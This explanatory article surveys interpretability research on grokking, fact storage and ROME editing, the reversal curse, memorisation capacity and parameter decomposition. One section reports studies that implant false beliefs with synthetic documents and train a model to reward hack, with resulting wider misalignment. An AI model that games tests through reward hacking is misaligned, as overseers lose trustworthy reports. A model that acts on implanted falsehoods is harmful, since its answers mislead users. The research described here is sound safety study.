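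McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency also narrows down the answer, but less precisely. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number in their trained networks grew in the same way.

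This scheme allows for different ways of computing each clue. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed clocks are pizzas too. They model each first-layer neuron as receiving one wave in a plus one wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the neurons receive only the sum of the two points, which is equivalent to the average the pizza uses. They examined two trained models published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, and found the same flat disc of averages in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result, whether attention was constant or learned. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

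There is strong evidence that the networks share a first step, but weaker evidence that they are the same throughout, because their output scores depend on a − b to different degrees. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the two as alternative algorithms, while citing the work that unifies them. All sides agree that these networks use circles and several frequencies, and that the final score contains cos(w(a + b − c)), but they disagree about how the network gets from the two inputs to their sum. Nanda and colleagues' ablations provide less evidence about that step, because they show that the network relies on cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), regardless of how it produces them.

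### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the network's behaviour appears unchanged. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output scores, so it falls as the algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

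| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Throughout circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly and most other pairs incorrectly. But the rising excluded loss shows that its correct answers depended more and more on the five frequencies. The method using these frequencies was largely in place before test accuracy jumped, but the remaining parts of the memorized solution still added misleading scores on new pairs.

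Suppose that for one new pair the algorithm puts the right answer 4 points ahead of a wrong one, while the remains of memorization put the wrong answer 6 points ahead. The network gets the pair wrong. If the 4 grows to 5.5 and the 6 shrinks to 5, it gets the pair right. Accuracy can therefore jump even when the weights change smoothly. This explains only part of the sudden improvement, because the test loss also dropped suddenly, and loss has no threshold between right and wrong. The restricted loss also bends where grokking begins, so the internal change was gradual but not perfectly even.

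These measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that reading the finished algorithm also doesn't explain why gradient descent found it.

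*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron in a network with one hidden layer. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency to some degree. All of them grow during training, but the frequency that starts out strongest, and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are best aligned, grows fastest. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Under those assumptions, one could in principle predict each neuron's frequency before training begins. The same pattern of growth appears in experiments with ReLU.

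He and colleagues also found that memorization is uneven. With p = 23, their network first learned the pairs whose mirror image, such as (4, 3) for (3, 4), was also in the training set. This learning spilled over to the remaining training pairs, on which accuracy fell to zero before the network learned them too.

### What causes the delay

Nanda and colleagues attribute the slow change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient is small, and weight decay favours whichever solution gets the same answers with smaller weights. The sum of squared weights in their network fell during circuit formation, then sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks didn't grok. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to predict "ungrokking"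 and then confirmed it by experiment. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too little data.

Still, weight decay cannot be the cause of grokking in every case. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so the weights do not have to shrink. In He and colleagues' network, the weights were still growing overall when the test loss dropped, although weight decay was already removing the losing frequencies from each neuron.

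The starting weights also affect the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to a mismatch between the weight sizes that suit the training data and those that suit new data. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cautions that similar learning curves can have different causes, so a late jump in another network's accuracy is not enough to show that a circuit had been forming all along.

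## Facts in a language model: finding them in the weights and rewriting them

The addition network could compute every sum with one method, but most facts about the world can't be worked out that way. The name "Space Needle" doesn't reveal the tower's location, so a language model that completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle" must have stored the answer during training. Facts are therefore a good test of whether researchers can find one item in the weights and change it without disturbing the rest.

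### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. Leaving out biases, such a layer computes

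FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the list of activations at one position, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU. Each row of K is a key, and its inner product with x measures how well the input matches it. Each key has a partner in V, called its value. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the strength of its key's match.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that matched each key best, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows.

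The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, and they agreed up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. A fact stored in such a layer is therefore more likely to come from many key-value pairs together than from one alone. The pairs are still a useful unit of study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to make activations readable, and finds only a small difference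 in interpretability.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. In the third, they add the same noise but restore the saved activations at one layer and one token, then measure how much of the lost probability returns. Repeating the third run for every layer and token maps where the information passes through the model.

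They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact.

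### Rewriting one matrix

To test this, they wrote false facts into a single feed-forward layer with a method they called rank-one model editing, or ROME. It changes only the layer's second matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix and W′ the new one. The column vector k is the subject's key, which is the activations that enter W at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts with different openings. The vector v is the output the experimenters want for that key, and Wk is the current output, so v − Wk is the correction. The raised T turns a column into a row. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions the layer's keys normally use, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that W′k is exactly v.

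A separate gradient descent finds v while the weights stay fixed. It searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", for example, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The formula then gives the matrix that sends k to v while changing the layer's outputs for the sampled keys as little as possible.

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The correction v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k to v and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, but it also sends (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). That input has an inner product of 0.8 with k, so its output changes by 0.8 times the correction. An ordinary gradient step spills over in the same way, since its update for a single token is also a rank-one matrix.

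The job of C is to steer the spillover away from inputs that matter. If the sample contained just the two keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), then C⁻¹k would be (1, −1.33), which is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), and the results would change as follows:

| Input | Before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with C from the two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
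| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |

The edit now leaves the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged but alters the output for (0, 1), which was not in the sample. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so C can reduce the damage to common inputs but can't eliminate it.

The edits were fairly precise. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact also succeeded in 100% of cases, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that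 he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predicted how well ROME edits worked, in a test of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. These results are evidence against the idea that ROME works because it changes the place where the model stored the fact, since edits should then work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

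Hase and colleagues' edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation across several editing methods, even when they scored reworded prompts and similar subjects, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

They explain this by suggesting that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so a strong enough edit in one can override the others. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored. The sixteen-sentence network had the same problem, since one could write "Fish have eggs" into eight weights that training had never used. Hase and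 colleagues still think tracing shows which activations carry a fact during the forward pass, but they treat where best to intervene as a separate question.

An inserted fact may be easier to locate than one the model learned in training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer by using the fact that a ROME update is rank-one, and uses the altered matrix to identify which relation the edit concerned.

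### Facts that follow from the edit

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) review work from 2023 and 2024 in which edited models usually failed when tested on such consequences of an edit. They then edit newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

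MEMIT, a successor to ROME that divides the update among several layers, often attached the new answer to the subject as a whole, not just to the edited relation. On a different question about the same subject, the edited models ranked the inserted answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. The formula helps explain this, because the key k comes from the subject's last token, which the model processes before the relation in a prompt like "The Space Needle is in". Any other question that starts with the subject will therefore produce nearly the same key and retrieve nearly the same v.

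Ye and colleagues argue that no edit request can rule this out, because it specifies the answer to only one prompt, and infinitely many models give that answer but differ on other prompts. Small details of the method determine which of these models the edit produces. Lowering the learning rate in the search for v from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the overspreading more than using a version of MEMIT that other researchers had designed for that purpose.

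Edited models did much better on questions about the consequences of an inserted fact when Ye and colleagues asked them in ordinary chat messages. Earlier tests had required the model to produce the final answer immediately, as the next words of a sentence. In the chat test, another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the inserted fact. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 after ROME edits and 6.4 without them, and after the edits 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got zero. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the edited model reasoned step by step. For example, if an edit changes only the stored location of the Space Needle to Paris, the model can work out which country the tower is in by first writing that it is in Paris and then using what it already stores about Paris. The earlier failures therefore seem partly due to the test format, though the edited models still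 confused different questions about the same subject.

### Facts stored in one direction

Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. The small matrix above has the same limitation, because it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) but does not send (0, 1) back to (1, 0).

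Ordinary training can have this effect too. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that no model could already know the answers, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes. One training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the reverse test gives the model the film and asks for the director. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the names is not always a fair test, because the relation may need to change as well. For example, "Anna is Ben's mother" does not imply that Ben is Anna's mother.

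Next-token training offers a simple reason for the failure. The director's name comes before the film in the sentence, so the loss rewards the model for predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem remains even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. They got far better results by also training on reversed text, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact.

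The reversal curse is avoidable in models that predict text from left to right. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data. However, according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), training methods that fix the curse seem to leave the two directions of a fact stored as separate entries. This matters for the dispute over separate beliefs, since people normally count knowing who directed a film and knowing which film that person directed as the same piece of knowledge.

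### Implanting a fact with documents

Another way to implant a fact is to fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents that treat it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

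One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered this indirectly, with requests for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with the implanted claims, except for the most blatant falsehoods, while AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. The comparison somewhat favours the documents, because they described the background and implications of each claim at length, while AlphaEdit could only insert the same material as a series of single sentences.

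Slocum and colleagues also warned the models that they had just been trained on something false and told them to answer from first principles, but this lowered agreement with the implanted claims only slightly. The same warning lowered agreement much more when the claim came only from a prompt. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to 1,200 tokens had little effect on its agreement with the implanted claims.

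Results from the activations were more mixed. A probe is a simple classifier trained to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true. Probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed the most plausible ones, such as false reports of events after the model's training data ended. Claims that contradict basic science were the least firmly implanted. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

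Even an implanted belief that passes such tests may not affect what the model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in a test to get a high score, as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then defended this view under questioning and in debate. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack. If the model had treated hacking as acceptable, learning to hack should not have made it behave worse in other ways. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent this wider misbehaviour, but training on the documents did not. Models trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained with neither the documents nor the instruction.

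Documents that created a new association worked better. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge right and wrong by consequences gave more consequence-based answers after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that they had too few documents to override a link that pretraining had already established. They tested one model in one training environment, so the boundary between new and existing associations is still uncertain. But the result is similar to that of the one-unit networks, which responded differently to further training even though their outputs were identical.

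### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers can also measure how much a model has stored without locating where it is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people whose birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers were chosen at random. Because the choices were random, they could calculate how much information the attributes contained. Specifying one of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, for example, and specifying all five attributes takes about 47 bits per person. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a trained model must have stored to predict the attributes as well as it did, and found about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of model.

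That figure is for facts that each appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the capacity fell to 1 bit. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits did not change the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens instead of facts. A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a compression program can use the model to record it in 100 bits, which saves 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training data and repeated the measurement with larger training sets until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

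The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably has several causes. The models trained on biographies also had to learn English and recognise the same fact in different wordings, whereas random sequences have no grammar or meaning to learn. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer relative to the amount of data, showing the model each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Both capacity estimates are lower bounds, since better training might fit more into the same parameters.

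Later measurements vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for a LoRA addition to Qwen2.5-1.5B, but zero for a smaller model on its largest dataset. The smaller model had learned something, since training shortened its code for new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the measure counts only savings below 704 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as a reasonable range for relating a model's size to the facts it can hold.

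None of these numbers shows where a fact is stored or what form it takes. Reordering the hidden units of a layer moves the weights that store its facts but leaves the capacity unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without feed-forward layers, and these still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. A standard transformer may do much of its recall in its feed-forward layers, but a transformer without them can store facts in its remaining weights.

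## A small language model split into parts: how far its weights can be read

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input. Researchers then study the parts to find out what each one does. ROME and similar methods instead begin with a fact the experimenter has picked and a guess about which layer to change.

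The two-weight network from earlier shows why the choice of split matters. Computing its output on (1, 1) or (1, −1) takes both parts if the parts are the individual weights, but only one if they are a multiple of (1, 1) and a multiple of (1, −1), as before. In a language model, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so the method has to find them.

### From APD to VPD

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces the approach to attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025. Each APD part was a complete set of weights, so every extra part took as much memory as the whole network. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these parts with rank-one matrices and tested them by removing random combinations. Both methods were mostly limited to toy networks. *Interpreting Language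 Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging combinations to remove, and applied it to a small but complete language model.

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. About 39 million of them are in the table that links tokens to activations, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not split. They split the 24 weight matrices that hold the other 28 million into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

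Training pushes the subcomponents towards four properties. They should add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should matter on any one input. Those that matter should be enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others are present. Each subcomponent should be as simple as possible.

To identify which subcomponents matter, a second network takes the model's activations and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. Weakening one with an importance of 0 by any amount, or removing it, should not change the output. Training lowers the importances as far as it can without spoiling the output. The second network is much larger than the model it helps to analyse: the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million parameters.

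A rank-one matrix isn't necessarily simple, because it can serve two unrelated purposes on different texts. VPD therefore adds a penalty for each subcomponent that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often it is used. A subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens gets a larger penalty than two that each matter on a quarter get together, which favours giving each purpose its own subcomponent.

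### Why unused parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough, because the parts' effects can cancel out. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to some output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output a lot, so VPD counts both as important.

Someone could also pass the weaker test without looking at the model's weights. For every text in the dataset, they could invent a part that produces the right output on that text, and mark it as important only there. With all the other parts off, this lookup table would reproduce the model perfectly on the dataset. It fails when the other parts can be on as well, because their outputs add up to nonsense.

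The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and another set does so on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. If explanations couldn't be combined, a researcher could explain many texts one by one without learning anything general about the model.

However, the test can be too strict, because under superposition even unused parts add a little noise. Suppose 50 unused parts each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01, so that they cancel out. An adversary could remove the 50 that subtract and raise the output by 0.5, although none of the parts was doing anything useful. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must make the same removals on every text in a batch. It can then exploit general flaws in the decomposition,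 but not the accidental noise on one text.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, mattered at any one token. The table gives the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
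| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each subcomponent, weakened by a random permitted amount | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its own training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above 0, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Its loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original, so the typical probability of the correct next token drops from 6.7% to 5.3%. The 11.8% figure makes the gap sound much larger because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

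The results are much worse when an adversary has time to search for harmful removals among the supposedly unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as the predictions move apart. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the model far worse than random. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above, but nobody knows how much. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals people would realistically make, and expect that much greater robustness is possible.

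Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Subcomponents are often spread across several of the units that engineers built into the network, such as attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, which researchers have usually studied one at a time. In this model, several heads in the second layer attend to the preceding few tokens, largely because of a single pair of subcomponents spread across those heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other subcomponents of the same matrix had very little effect.

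### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept this prediction while an adversary altered the rest, and found a set of 150.

The two strongest influences on the answer come from "princess" and "lost". At "princess", subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer respond to female words, among other things. Attention in the last layer copies the result to the position of "lost", where another subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Deleting that subcomponent from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". Separately, the verb "lost" acts through the third feed-forward layer to make a pronoun more likely to come next.

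Six subcomponents cover both routes. With only those six switched on at the relevant positions, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and the same six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". They are only part of the model's method, because the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses which of the other subcomponents to switch back on. In the full model, some of those others push towards different words, and further ones counteract them. The six-part version gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does because it leaves out this competition.

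Identifying a circuit by switching everything else off can mislead, because a small set of parts can be sufficient to produce an answer without being how the network normally produces it. Even the set of 150 parts is incomplete, since an adversary can still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443.

The same analysis of "The prince lost" gave 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. It also gave a different minimal set of six. When the model ran on the princess sentence with only those six, it produced "his". Bushnaq and colleagues think this suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

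### Rewriting single parts

If a subcomponent does a particular job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of them, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

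A ROME edit also adds a rank-one matrix, but it takes its read direction from the name of one subject, whereas the hand edit here used a direction the decomposition had already found in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained LoRA additions to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the hand edit on the tokens around an emoticon, but more in the rest of the corpus. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures, so the hand edit was not the best way to make the change. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked the task because the model had parts devoted to it. However, the comparison slightly favours LoRA, because they used the subcomponent to find the training examples.

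Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a harder test on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token table. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, splits only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. They chose two lines common in Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Some of the 248 subcomponents they found mattered for only one of the two lines. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one line erased that line's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text.

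They then picked two pairs of these specific subcomponents and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited models completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in ordinary code, and most other predictions barely changed. The decomposition's training had not rewarded parts for working after being rewired, so this result is better evidence than the loss figures that the parts correspond to something in the model. It also nearly meets the standard for a separable representation, at least for two short memorised sequences. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect removing knowledge about the world to be harder.

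Checking against other text is essential to the method. An ordinary decomposition run on the two lines alone reproduced both completions, but deleting any of its parts damaged predictions on other text. The two lines use only a few directions in each matrix, so the parts could take any value in all the other directions.

### Large weights that do harm

Another way to read a network is to write out how strongly each input affects each output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this at Anthropic with a one-layer transformer of 2.9 million parameters, in which all information passes through a shared channel of 256 numbers. They multiplied the matrices on either side of this channel to get one number, which they call a virtual weight, for each pair of endpoints, such as an input token and an output token. For the feed-forward layer,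 they replaced the neurons with 4,096 more readable features. The result had about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the original number of parameters.

The channel is too narrow for so many connections to be set independently. Strengthening one changes others that share its directions, just as the three features on two neurons interfered with one another. Some connections are therefore large only as a side effect of learning others. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it has no real effect on the model's behaviour or makes that behaviour worse.

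The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces. After "IN" it should predict "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights in order of size would wrongly conclude that the model had learned a spelling rule linking "IN" to "utions".

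Turner and colleagues separate such cases with two measurements. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when someone removes a connection, so it is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct connection of strength w to an output token, it is

effectiveness ≈ ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability that the model gives the output token. For example, a connection of strength 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000002 when its source is fully active (s = 1). A connection of strength 0.5 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.02, or 10,000 times as much. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN", because other parts of the model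 reliably outvote it. Ranked by effectiveness, the connection from "IN" to "E" comes second.

The ranking doesn't remove all the harmful connections. Helpful and harmful ones are mixed in the middle of the range, but those at the top are all helpful. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful one scores at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, or 17 times the original model's parameter count. Cutting the connections down to the original number of parameters badly damaged the model's predictions. A better ranking would not help much, because nearly half of a random sample of connections had positive average helpfulness. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4%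 of connections provide 90% of that help.

They think the difficulty lies mainly in describing the model through individual tokens and features, and that the same weights might look much simpler in other terms. For instance, one connection between parts of speech might replace thousands between words. The two ways of splitting the two-weight network are a small example of this. Parameter decomposition is a search for such terms, but Turner and colleagues expect the connections between VPD's subcomponents to show interference too.

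### Reading one weight at a time

Another option is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, which makes different computations less likely to share the remaining weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether they could briefly describe when each remaining weight matters.

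The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for those places, and the researchers kept the best. To test a rule, they put the weight back only at the tokens the rule picks out. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and putting the weight back everywhere else undid no more than 25%. They also rejected any rule that covered more than half of all tokens, since a rule like "always" would otherwise pass easily.

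They report that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description that works, depending on how strict the test is. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights whose rule passed a test on text not used to write the rule, and the percentage whose rule passed a stricter test across ten such texts.

| Model | Weights forced to zero | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
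| Sparse, trained on Python code | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

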